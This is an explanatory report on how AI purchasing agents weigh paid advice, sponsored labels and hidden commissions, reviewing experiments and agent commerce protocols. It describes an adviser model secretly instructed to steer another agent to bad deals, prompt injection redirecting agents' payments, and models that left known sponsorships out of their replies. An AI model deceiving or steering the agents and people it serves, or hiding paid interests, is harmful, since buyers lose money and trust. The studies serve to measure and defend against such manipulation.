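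If the commission is hidden, the agent has to guess. Suppose it thinks the adviser is equally likely to be unpaid or to earn the commission of 3. It then averages the two cases, as in the last row of the table.

| What the agent knows about the adviser | Says "book" if the hotel is good | Says "book" if the hotel is bad | Chance the hotel is good after "book" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unpaid | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
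| It earns a commission of 3 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| It is equally likely to be either | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

An agent that can't tell paid advisers from unpaid ones has to apply the figure of 0.63 to both. This helps the paid adviser, whose recommendation would otherwise count for nothing, and hurts the unpaid one, whose recommendation deserved 0.88. The honest adviser can lose business as a result. Suppose the agent has already found another hotel that is certain to be worth 0.5 to the traveller. The Harbour is the better choice only if its chance of being good is above 75 per cent. The agent would book the Harbour if it knew the adviser was unpaid, but because it can't tell, it books the other hotel.

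The size of the commission also matters. If it were 1 instead of 3, the chance that the hotel is good would be 0.66 instead of 0.50. The adviser's concern for the traveller, λ, can matter even more. With a commission of 3 but a λ of 0.9, the chance rises to 0.92, which is higher than with an unpaid adviser whose λ is 0.5. A paid adviser that says "skip" deserves a great deal of trust because it is arguing against its own interest, and the chance that the hotel is good then falls to about 0.02.

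These numbers are invented, and a real agent would struggle to estimate the real ones. It might learn that the commission is €51, but it would still have to guess what a quiet room is worth to the traveller and how much weight the adviser's operator gives to customers' interests.

### Tests with stated motives

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at pictures of coloured circles and estimated how many more were blue than yellow. One copy of the model went first, with easier pictures. A second copy guessed from a harder version, then saw a number from the first copy. This number was either advice, which didn't have to be honest, or the first copy's actual answer, which the second had "spied".

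Both models moved their guesses further towards an answer they had spied on than towards one given as advice, as people had done in the original experiment. They also moved further when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it. But asking the models to reason step by step made them give more weight to both advice and spied answers. In three of four cases they moved more than 60 per cent of the way towards the other player's number, while people had moved 34 per cent of the way after advice and 37 per cent after spying.

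The second experiment is closer to a disclosed commission. The models considered a recommendation for a credit card, a medicine or a house. In the credit card version, the speaker was a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up. Each model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100 for each of the sixteen combinations. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to the speaker.

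Wu and colleagues put those last two sets of ratings into the rational model. They then compared the language model's ratings of the offer with the rational model's predictions and with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of figures being compared rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
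|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, had correlations of only 0.29 to 0.61 with the rational model. The weaker results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are more surprising. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the listener itself, but −0.14 when a user had received the recommendation and asked it for help. The traveller's agent is between these roles, since it receives the adviser's message itself but chooses for someone else. All three reasoning models are early ones, so later ones may do better.

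Even the high correlations don't show that the discounts were large enough, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the ratings. A model whose rating of the credit card fell from 80 to 78 as the bonus rose could score as well as one whose rating fell from 80 to 20, yet only the second would be likely to choose a different card. The set-up also made the motive easy to notice, because each model rated all sixteen speakers in one conversation, in which little changed except the speaker and the bonus. A shopping agent usually reads one adviser's recommendation, along with a lot of other text.

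### Real advertisements

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand and product names from transcripts of 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments in YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was. The researchers tested each model under four conditions, with the model answering either directly or after reasoning, and either for itself or for a user.

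The correlation with the rational model, which had been around 0.8 to 0.9 for these models, now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's "intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all twelve combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. The largest rise was for GPT-4o answering a user directly, from −0.01 to 0.31, which is still far below the results with stated bonuses.

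Length seems to be part of the problem. Even with the added sentence, the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest quarter in ten of the twelve combinations. In the other two, both correlations were practically zero. An adviser that surrounds its recommendation with several paragraphs about Lisbon might therefore make the agent less vigilant without hiding anything.

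A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models were gullible. All 300 segments were sponsored, so the experiment couldn't test whether the models discount paid messages more than unpaid ones. The products also differed, and a model may have rated one higher because the transcript gave better reasons to buy it. The rational model doesn't account for those reasons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been responding to signs of the speaker's competence. The experiment does show that the models' assessments of a channel and its incentives were only weakly related to their assessments of what it was selling.

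### Advice from another agent

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, with an AI agent as the adviser. In their shopping task, an agent had to find the best deal among four listings for the same item, such as a car or a computer, while avoiding a scam. The researchers used real listings from Facebook Marketplace and the classified-ads site Kijiji, including scams that the sites later removed.

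The adviser was GPT-5, which had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best deal, sometimes towards the worst one. The agent received the adviser's message as an outside "suggestion" that it could ignore. The table shows how often each model chose the best of the four listings across ten tasks.

| Agent's model | No adviser | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
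|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 68% | 22% | 92% |

With a harmful adviser, the agents did slightly worse than picking a listing at random. Being good at the task gave little protection, and the performance of Qwen3.8-27B, the best shopper on its own, fell the most. Results were similar in two other tasks, finding a safe download on the web and choosing a repair for faulty software. Across all three tasks, average success fell from 71 to 31 per cent.

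The harmful messages read much like ordinary sales talk. In one example, the adviser promoted a 1969 convertible listed at about half the price of its rivals. It praised the car's new engine and lack of rust and told the agent to "bank" the savings. A helpful adviser treated the same car's low price as a reason for caution.

This adviser was more hostile than most paid advisers would be. The Lisbon adviser wants a commission, and the hotel that pays it will often suit the traveller too. Robinson and colleagues gave the agents no information about the adviser's incentives, so the results show how much these models trust an unknown adviser by default, but are weak evidence of how they would respond to a stated commission. The study used only ten shopping tasks, so differences between individual models may be due to chance, but the overall drop is large and appears in every model.

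In a second version of the experiment, the researchers asked each agent to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against its goal) to 1 (ideal) before seeing the consequences. In the shopping task, the average rating was −0.48 for harmful suggestions and 0.65 for helpful ones. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could tell good advice from bad, and failed because they trusted the adviser without checking. That seems plausible, although asking for a rating may have prompted the scrutiny that was otherwise missing.

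### Making an agent more vigilant

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to warn the agent in its instructions that the recommendation could be "helpful or manipulative", and to tell it to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct. With a harmful adviser, this raised average success in the shopping task from 22 to about 50 per cent.

The other remedy, which they call a vigilance harness, is software that splits the decision into separate requests to a language model. One request extracts the action that the adviser wants. Another rates that action as v, from −1 to 1, without seeing the adviser's arguments. A third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness then updates a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5:

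new trust = old trust + 0.5 · |v| · (p − old trust)

Here p is the probability that the adviser is helpful, which the harness calculates from v and the old trust score using Bayes' rule. For a first message, p is (1 + v)/2. If the suggested action's rating, v, is −0.5, p is 0.25 and trust falls to about 0.44. If v is 0.9, p is 0.95 and trust rises to about 0.70. When the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if the trust score is higher than the model's estimated success rate when acting alone.

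This test is hard for a single recommendation to pass. A model that succeeds 68 per cent of the time on its own would need to rate the suggestion above about 0.85 for the harness to follow it. After one message, trust can't rise above 0.75, so a model with Qwen3.8-27B's success rate of 80 per cent would never follow a first suggestion that it disagreed with.

With the harness, average success in the shopping task was 67 per cent with a harmful adviser and 72 per cent with a helpful one, both close to the 68 per cent that agents achieved with no adviser. The harness protected agents mainly by making them rely on their own judgement, so they lost most of the benefit of good advice. The simple warning also reduced success with a helpful adviser by 20 percentage points.

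An agent can rely on its own judgement only if it has the relevant information. In the shopping task, the agent could read all four listings. The traveller's agent may have asked the adviser because it couldn't tell from the hotels' websites which rooms are quiet. It could still compare prices and locations before reading the adviser's reply, but to judge the noise it would need another source or some idea of the adviser's motives.

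Agents take account of who is speaking, though not always for good reasons. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that 12 agent models, searching for items in three domains, favoured some sources even when the items met the same requirements, and that these preferences sometimes accompanied less suitable choices. Controlled experiments confirmed that the source's identity affected the choice. Agents might therefore give extra trust to a travel adviser with a familiar name, regardless of who was paying it. Supplying missing information about the items or asking agents to reconsider their assumptions about the source reduced these source preferences.

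### Detecting unlabelled advertising

If an agent can't rely on the speaker to disclose a payment, it could look for signs of advertising in the text. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested this on human advertising with *CHASM* (2025), a collection of 4,992 posts from the Chinese social network RedNote that excludes posts labelled as advertising. Five student annotators looked for signs such as purchase links, exaggerated praise and a focus on one brand, and identified 612 posts as covert advertisements. Another 1,127 posts discussed products without appearing to advertise them.

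Zheng and colleagues asked 15 models that can read both text and images to pick out covert advertisements from a collection of posts. GPT-4o had the best overall score without examples or extra training. It caught 84 per cent of the advertisements, but only 46 per cent of the posts it flagged were advertisements. In a typical thousand posts from the collection, it would catch about 103 of 123 advertisements and wrongly flag nearly 120 ordinary posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92 per cent of the advertisements, but only 27 per cent of the posts it flagged were advertisements. Reasoning models had no clear advantage, and giving models a few worked examples usually didn't help.

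Training on the collection helped considerably. After training, Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, caught 73 per cent of the advertisements, and 78 per cent of the posts it flagged were advertisements. In the same thousand posts, it would catch about 90 advertisements and wrongly flag about 25 other posts. The model caught only 44 per cent of the advertisements when Zheng and colleagues trained it without readers' comments, where sellers often put links or invitations to message them privately. An agent that receives only the text of a post would miss those clues and any in the images.

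The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better at this. Nobody checked who had been paid, which is a more lasting problem. The annotators judged each post by its appearance, and their initial agreement was only moderate. If a paid post was subtle enough to fool them, they labelled it as ordinary, and a detector that missed it would be scored as correct.

Advertisements written by language models have been easier to find, at least in experiments. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues made a first attempt in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). They had GPT-4 insert advertisements into answers from Microsoft Copilot and the chatbot YouChat, and found that small language models trained for the purpose could reliably identify them. The researchers also found wording that resembled advertising in the original answers, especially where a chatbot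 had reused text from a brand's official website.

A seller could try to avoid detection by changing the style of its advertisements. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained seven detectors on an existing collection of chatbot answers, some with inserted advertisements. They then had language models write new advertisements for the 1,904 test answers that contained one, in four styles that were overt or covert and appealed to emotion or reason. Some of the new advertisements came from newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4.

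The next table gives the share of advertisements that three of the detectors each caught. The last column covers covert advertisements that appealed to reason and came from the newer models.

| Detector | Original advertisements | Covert, appealing to reason, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, classifying each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, classifying pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
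| Random forest, using only which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

ModernBERT, a language model small enough to run with little compute, was very accurate throughout and raised few false alarms. The simplest detector missed more than half of the covert advertisements. Covert advertisements were harder to detect than overt ones in nearly every comparison, and appeals to reason were usually harder to detect than appeals to emotion. The Lisbon adviser makes a covert appeal to reason when it recommends the Harbour for its thick windows and short walk to the conference.

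ModernBERT's success may not carry over to that case, though. Heineking and colleagues had the advertisements added to finished answers, so each advertisement was a separate piece of text from a different writer. They note that they haven't tested answers influenced by commercial interests from the start. The Lisbon adviser would write its whole reply with the commission in its instructions, so there would be no boundary between advertisement and answer for a detector to find.

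Some of the persuasion may not look like advertising. The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested also played down the alternatives, and a detector that searches for promotional language would be unlikely to flag a dull sentence about the Garden.

Even a good detector can only change the agent's estimate of how likely a payment is. In the hotel example, an agent that saw an even chance of a hidden commission put the chance of a good hotel at 0.63. If a detector flagged the adviser's reply and the agent raised its estimate of a commission to 80 per cent, the chance of a good hotel would fall to 0.55. If the reply passed and the agent lowered that estimate to 10 per cent, the chance would rise to 0.81. An agent relying on the detector would therefore trust a paid adviser that wrote plainly more than an unpaid one that happened to write like a brochure.

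## Does a sponsored label change what a receiving agent chooses?

In most experiments so far, a "Sponsored" label makes an AI agent less likely to choose the product. In the main shopping experiment, the effect is small, and a better position on the page or an endorsement can easily outweigh it. Researchers know less about whether labels lead agents to better choices, and almost nothing about whether agents pass a disclosure on to the people they work for.

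A sponsored label can work by changing the agent's choice, by improving it or by informing the buyer, but most experiments measure only whether the choice changes. Suppose the travel adviser's reply marks the Harbour as sponsored, and the traveller's agent books the Garden instead because of the label. The new choice is better only if the Garden suits the traveller more. Whichever hotel the agent books, the traveller may never learn that the Harbour pays the adviser.

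### A randomised test in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what makes an agent pick one product over another. The shop's page shows eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and instructions to buy a good product for a typical person with no particular requirements. It explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart.

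The researchers took listings from Amazon and generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. In each version, they shuffled the products and changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached badges, which were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a notice that only a few items remained. They assigned these at random, so the sponsored products were no better or worse on average than the rest.

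Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U. The score adds up the effects of the product's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

If all eight products have the same score, each has a 12.5 per cent chance. If one of them then gets a badge that adds b to its score, the part that the scores share cancels out, and its chance becomes

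P(badged product) = e^b / (e^b + 7)

For GPT-4.1, b for the "Sponsored" badge was −0.248. Since e^(−0.248) is 0.78, the labelled product's chance of being chosen falls to 0.78 / 7.78, or 10.0 per cent. The next table applies the same formula to the estimates in the October 2025 version of the paper.

| Model | b for "Sponsored" | Chance with "Sponsored" | b for "Overall Pick" | Chance with "Overall Pick" |
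|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.135 | 11.1% | 1.060 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.248 | 10.0% | 0.802 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.263 | 9.9% | 1.897 | 48.8% |

All three models chose products less often when they carried the sponsored label, though the estimated effect for Claude Sonnet 4 is only just distinguishable from zero. The differences between models in the size of this penalty could be due to chance. The models differed much more in their response to "Overall Pick", which made a product nearly four times as likely to be chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash and about twice as likely to be chosen by GPT-4.1.

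The agents may not have been reacting to payment itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash penalised the low-stock notice (−0.342) at least as much as sponsorship, so it may have been responding to marketing in general. The other two models showed no clear response to the low-stock notice.

These models are now old, and updates can change an agent's behaviour. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. The response to labels seems more stable, at least in direction. A later poster on the study covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. In it, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues again report that a sponsored tag makes agents less likely to choose a product and that a platform endorsement makes them more likely to choose it.

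### What a seller gets in return for the label

The logit model implies that, to offset the label, a seller would have to cut its price by about 8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 14 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 11 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sellers usually pay for a better position, and the label comes with it. If an agent picks a bottom-row product 10 per cent of the time, the model's estimates imply that moving it to the top row with a sponsored label would raise that to about 25 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 per cent with GPT-4.1. The figure would rise only to 11 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices depended less on row. The label reduces the seller's gain from advertising but doesn't eliminate it in these examples.

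Sellers may gain less from a high position on the page as agents improve. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. Like people, the agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort. If a seller gains less from a high position, the label's penalty cancels a larger share of that gain.

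The paid travel adviser tells the traveller's agent which hotel is best, which is closer to an "Overall Pick" badge than to a place in the top row. A disclosure would then have to offset the effect of an endorsement. If the two effects in the table add up, as the logit model assumes, a product with both the sponsored label and the "Overall Pick" badge would have a 26 per cent chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4, 20 per cent by GPT-4.1 and 42 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well above 12.5 per cent. An agent might react differently if it learned that the seller had paid for the endorsement itself, which ACES did not test.

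### Web pages and structured data

An agent that reads a product feed doesn't see boxes, colours or rows. To test whether this matters, Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiments with a ranked list of products in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each product had named fields, and in the sample that Besbes and colleagues show, one field is "sponsored": true.

The agents still penalised sponsored products and strongly favoured the shop's pick. Position still mattered, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third product in the list while the other two models favoured the first. An agent therefore doesn't need to see a label on a screen to respond to it. A data field also makes clear which product is sponsored, since it is part of that product's record. But a true-or-false field doesn't show who paid or on what terms.

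Allouah and colleagues also tried changing the agents' instructions. Telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect on their choices, whether they used the web page or the data feed. When the instructions also told them to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge, so a buyer can weaken a platform's endorsement by stating what matters.

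### Labels on sales language

The label had a much larger effect when agents chose between tools. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) studied registries, public directories where agents find tools such as weather services. Providers write their own descriptions there, and the Lisbon adviser could have an entry too.

In an exploratory experiment, Wang gave five models a choice between two descriptions of the same tool, one neutral and one full of sales language. Wang then added a "Sponsored" label to the second. The table gives the approximate share of trials in which each model chose the sales-heavy description.

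| Model | Without a label | With "Sponsored" | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 92% | −3 |
| o4-mini | 92% | 58% | −34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 56% | −26 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81% | 54% | −27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 39% | −29 |

Percentage points aren't directly comparable with the ACES results, because a product with a 12.5 per cent chance of being chosen can't lose 30 points. On the logit scale, the label's effect on the four models that responded clearly would be a b of about −1.2 to −2.1, still several times larger than in ACES. One likely reason is that Wang's tools did the same job, so the agent had little else to go on, whereas ACES gave it prices, ratings and reviews. For this experiment, Wang also picked subjects where earlier runs had shown large effects, so the results may overstate a label's effect elsewhere.

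Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred the labelled description. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners had even less effect. It reduced Claude's choices of the sales-heavy tool by 12 points and made no clear difference to the other four models. An agent seems to need to know which option has a commercial interest behind it, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle stated motives better than motives they have to infer.

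A study by Wadi and Ma, cited by Wang, found that an agent's treatment of sponsored listings depends on whom it is instructed to serve. In ACES, the instructions described the agents as personal shopping assistants. A booking platform's own agent, told to serve the platform, might not penalise the label.

### Agents on a hotel-booking site

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, tested something closer to the traveller's task. They built a German-language hotel-booking site with a banner advertisement for the Boutique Hotel L'Amour, a sponsored listing for a hotel called Château Romance, and a grid of ordinary listings. Agents received ten requests, mostly for romantic holidays, and attempted each one ten times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash controlled the browser through a program that reads the page's underlying code. OpenAI's Operator,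 a browsing agent, worked mainly from screenshots.

All three agents made most of their bookings through the two advertisements. The count was 65 of 84 for GPT-4o, 51 of 70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 32 of 43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude never clicked the sponsored listing in this version of the site, but the hotel may explain this better than the label does. When the researchers put the word "Valentine's" into the listing's image, Claude booked Château Romance in 8 of 20 attempts at two Valentine's Day requests.

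How well the text matched the request seems to have mattered more than whether it was an advertisement. When asked for something cheap, the agents chose a €139 hotel, which neither advertisement promoted, at least 90 per cent of the time. The banner offered a romantic stay in Paris with champagne and a candlelit dinner, which closely matched most of the other requests.

Stöckl and Nitu show that agents will book through advertisements. Because they didn't test the site without advertisements or vary the disclosure, their results don't show how many bookings the advertisements caused or whether a clearer label would have prevented any.

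Agents can also miss an advertisement that people would see. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's home page. Some agents ignored an advertisement until the researchers added text descriptions and other machine-readable markup, after which those agents could reliably click on it. Advertisers therefore have a reason to add such markup to their offers. If they do but leave the word "Sponsored" in an image, an agent that reads only the code will get the offer without the label.

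### Other claims on the same page

A sponsored label is one short phrase that competes with many others that push an agent toward buying a product. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of some of these phrases in more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models, using software that edits a web page before the agent reads it. They varied prices, ratings, the order of products, and nudges such as appeals to authority, popularity and scarcity, but they didn't test a disclosure of payment.

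The nudges consistently shifted the agents' choices, even between otherwise identical products, and the agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these changes. A label might therefore be more useful with agents, since one that overreacts to "experts recommend this" could also overreact to "Sponsored". But sellers write most of the page and can add as many favourable phrases as they like around one required label.

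Wang measured the effect of such phrases in a second, preregistered study, using praise that contained no checkable information. Combining four kinds of praise, including superlatives and claims of popularity, raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points with both GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. It also raised the share of GPT-5.4-nano's choices that went to a tool whose stated limit, such as a maximum file size, was too low for the task, from 16 to 51 per cent. When Wang moved the limits into structured fields and removed the sales text, the model chose the capable tool 88 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when praise and limits were mixed in prose. Removing persuasive text may therefore work better than labelling it, although Wang tested the two remedies in separate experiments.

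Familiar names can have a similar effect to praise. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time, but a small difference between products was enough to end this advantage. If a model already favours a famous hotel chain's name, a sponsored label may have little effect on whether it chooses that chain.

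Stronger models may resist some of these claims. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents chose between simulated Mexican restaurants or building contractors, some of which tried to manipulate them. The researchers measured success by how much money the manipulative businesses received. Their tactics included:

- fabricated endorsements and certifications;
- false claims of popularity and customer satisfaction;
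- attempts to create fear about choosing a competitor;
- prompt injection.

The most advanced models largely resisted the psychological tactics, but some could still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507, did much worse. Fake endorsements and claims of popularity led them to pay the manipulative businesses more, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments.

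This result is more encouraging than that of Cherep and colleagues, who found every kind of nudge effective on average. The difference may come partly from the task. An agent choosing between two identical products may find nothing to distinguish them except a claim of popularity. Wang's tools were also nearly interchangeable, which suggests that labels and sales language have the most influence when the options are similar.

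### When avoiding the sponsored product is a mistake

An agent that buys fewer sponsored products doesn't necessarily buy better ones. In ACES, the researchers assigned the sponsored label at random, so it carried no information about quality. An agent that penalized products for the label was therefore more likely to pass over the best item on the page when that item had the label.

Suppose the Harbour and the Garden are equally good, but the Harbour costs €170 a night and the Garden €180. If GPT-4.1 weighed price for hotels as it did for the products in ACES, and had only these two to choose from, it would pick the Harbour 52 per cent of the time without a label and 46 per cent of the time with a "Sponsored" label on the Harbour. Even though the label was accurate, it would make the traveller more likely to pay €10 a night extra for an equally good hotel.

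An experiment has to establish which product is best for the buyer to tell good responses from bad ones. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) does this for another kind of steering, the questions a shopping assistant asks before it recommends something. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of 40 simulated purchases. After neutral questions, a language model chose the sponsored product in exactly those 16 cases. After questions that favoured the sponsor, it chose the sponsored product in 28, and all 12 changes left the buyer worse off.

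An agent that refused every sponsored product would have avoided those 12 mistakes but made 16 others. The best policy depends on how often the sponsored product is the right one, which an agent in a real market won't know. The study didn't label the sponsored products, so it can't show whether a disclosure would have prevented the 12 bad choices without also preventing the 16 good ones.

The vigilance model suggests a better response than a fixed penalty. In the earlier example, a large commission made the adviser's recommendation worthless, but it wasn't evidence against the Harbour. A sensible agent would ignore the advice and compare the three hotels on price, location and noise. Marking the Harbour down would make sense only if hotels that pay commissions tend to be worse, perhaps because they raise prices to cover the cost. Such hotels could also be better, as Sahni and Nair suggest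 for restaurants that buy advertising.

An agent also has to make that comparison reliably. When Allouah and colleagues gave models eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the better one about 15 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29 per cent. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, some models treated small differences in price or rating as insignificant or as display errors. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger. An agent that can't tell which of two hotels is slightly better can still choose the wrong one without the influence of a paid recommendation.

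### A label on a listing and a disclosure by an adviser

Almost all of this evidence concerns labels on listings. A "Sponsored" label on a toothpaste usually means that the seller paid for the product's position, and the agent can still read the price and rating itself. When the travel adviser discloses a commission, the disclosure affects how much the agent should trust everything the adviser has written, including its description of the Garden and its choice of which hotels to mention.

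An agent that treats the adviser's disclosure like a label on a listing might rank the Harbour lower but still believe the claim that the Garden is noisy. It would then book the third hotel, the Station, because a paid adviser had criticized the Garden. ACES couldn't detect this mistake, because its sponsored listings contained no claims about other products.

No one seems to have tested what a buyer's agent chooses when an advising agent discloses a commission to it. Other experiments cover parts of this case. Wu and colleagues told models what a speaker stood to gain, but asked them to rate one offer rather than choose between several. Robinson and colleagues had one agent advise another that was choosing between listings, but they didn't disclose the adviser's incentives.

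### Does the disclosure reach the buyer?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often an agent repeats a disclosure when it summarises a message for its user or for another agent. The nearest evidence comes from Stöckl and Nitu, who listed ten items from the banner for the Hotel L'Amour, including its name, prices, champagne reception and Valentine's discount, and checked how many appeared in their agents' final answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated 36 per cent of them, and the other two models about 12 per cent.

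The agents sometimes used the advertisement without booking through it. In one version of the site, Gemini 2.0 Flash booked the L'Amour nine times from the ordinary listings, and each time its explanation drew on the banner. Claude did the same in all of its bookings of that hotel. Someone who checked only which link the agent clicked would have concluded that advertising played no part. Stöckl and Nitu counted the promotional phrases but not whether the agents attributed them to an advertisement, so it is unclear whether a user who heard about the champagne would also have learned that the detail came from an advertisement.

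Disclosures are likely to get lost in summaries, because a summary keeps what seems relevant to the request and the traveller asked only for a quiet hotel. In the flight-booking simulations, models that knew about a sponsorship usually left it out of their replies. But those models worked for the company that benefited, and an agent working for the traveller has no such reason to leave it out.

Losses would also build up along a chain of agents. If each agent passes on a disclosure with probability s, it survives n summaries with probability sⁿ. At 80 per cent per summary, a disclosure would get through three agents only about half the time. Qiu and Mei add that early decisions in such a chain can sharply limit what happens later. An adviser that recommends the Harbour may lead the next agent to search only for waterfront hotels. By the time the last agent compares prices, both the recommendation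 and its disclosure may have disappeared from the conversation.

An experiment set up much like the Lisbon case could measure all of this. Researchers would write several hundred hotel requests, each with three hotels and a known best choice, and make the sponsored hotel the best one in half of them. An advising agent would recommend the sponsored hotel to a buyer's agent, which would book a hotel and report to its user. The researchers would choose at random whether the adviser's message contained no disclosure, only the word "Sponsored", a sentence stating who paid and how much, or the same facts in a data field.

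Each message should also include an ordinary detail of similar length and position, such as the reception's opening hours. Normal shortening would remove the opening hours and the commission equally often, so if agents dropped the commission more often, something about disclosures would be making them leave it out. Some of the buyers' agents should have instructions to report any payment behind a recommendation, since one added line might solve most of the problem. Others should receive the advice through one or two further agents, to test whether losses build up as the formula predicts.

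The researchers would then record which hotel the agent booked, whether it was the best one, and whether the report mentioned the payment and connected it with the right hotel. They should also ask people who had read only the report who they thought had paid for the recommendation, because a vague phrase such as "partner hotel" can remain in every summary without readers learning who paid.

Cases where the agent rejected the sponsored hotel would need separate treatment. An agent that learns of the commission and books the Garden might reasonably leave the Harbour's payment out of a short report, because it no longer affects the booking. But if the adviser also exaggerated the Garden's noise and the agent therefore booked the Station, the payment did affect the booking, and the traveller would have no way of knowing.

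## Do agent commerce protocols say who is paying?

An agent commerce protocol is a shared technical standard that agents use to find products, exchange offers, advertise or pay. These protocols can easily carry a disclosure, such as a statement that a hotel pays an adviser, but they don't all require one. The Ad Context Protocol has a field for who pays for advertising in the messages businesses send each other. It also includes a standard for conversations between an assistant and a brand's agent, but the published list of fields for those conversations has none for a sponsor, a payer or a disclosure. Some smaller proposals require a label or the sponsor's name.

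### What each layer carries

A single hotel booking could involve several protocols. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most general ones. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Dappier's *Sales Agent MCP* explains that an MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for the data it uses. A travel adviser could offer its hotel comparison as one of these tools and state its commission in every result, but whoever designed the tool would decide whether to include it.

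Other protocols deal with shopping. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and Shopify, let an agent complete a purchase with a merchant. The Agent Payments Protocol and the card networks' own schemes cover how to prove that the buyer authorised a payment.

In these protocols, the payer is the traveller. The traveller pays the Harbour €340, and the Harbour later pays the adviser €51 under a separate contract. The booking and card payment can go through correctly without anyone mentioning the €51. The purchase record would include it only if the protocol's designers had provided a field for it and the companies had filled it in.

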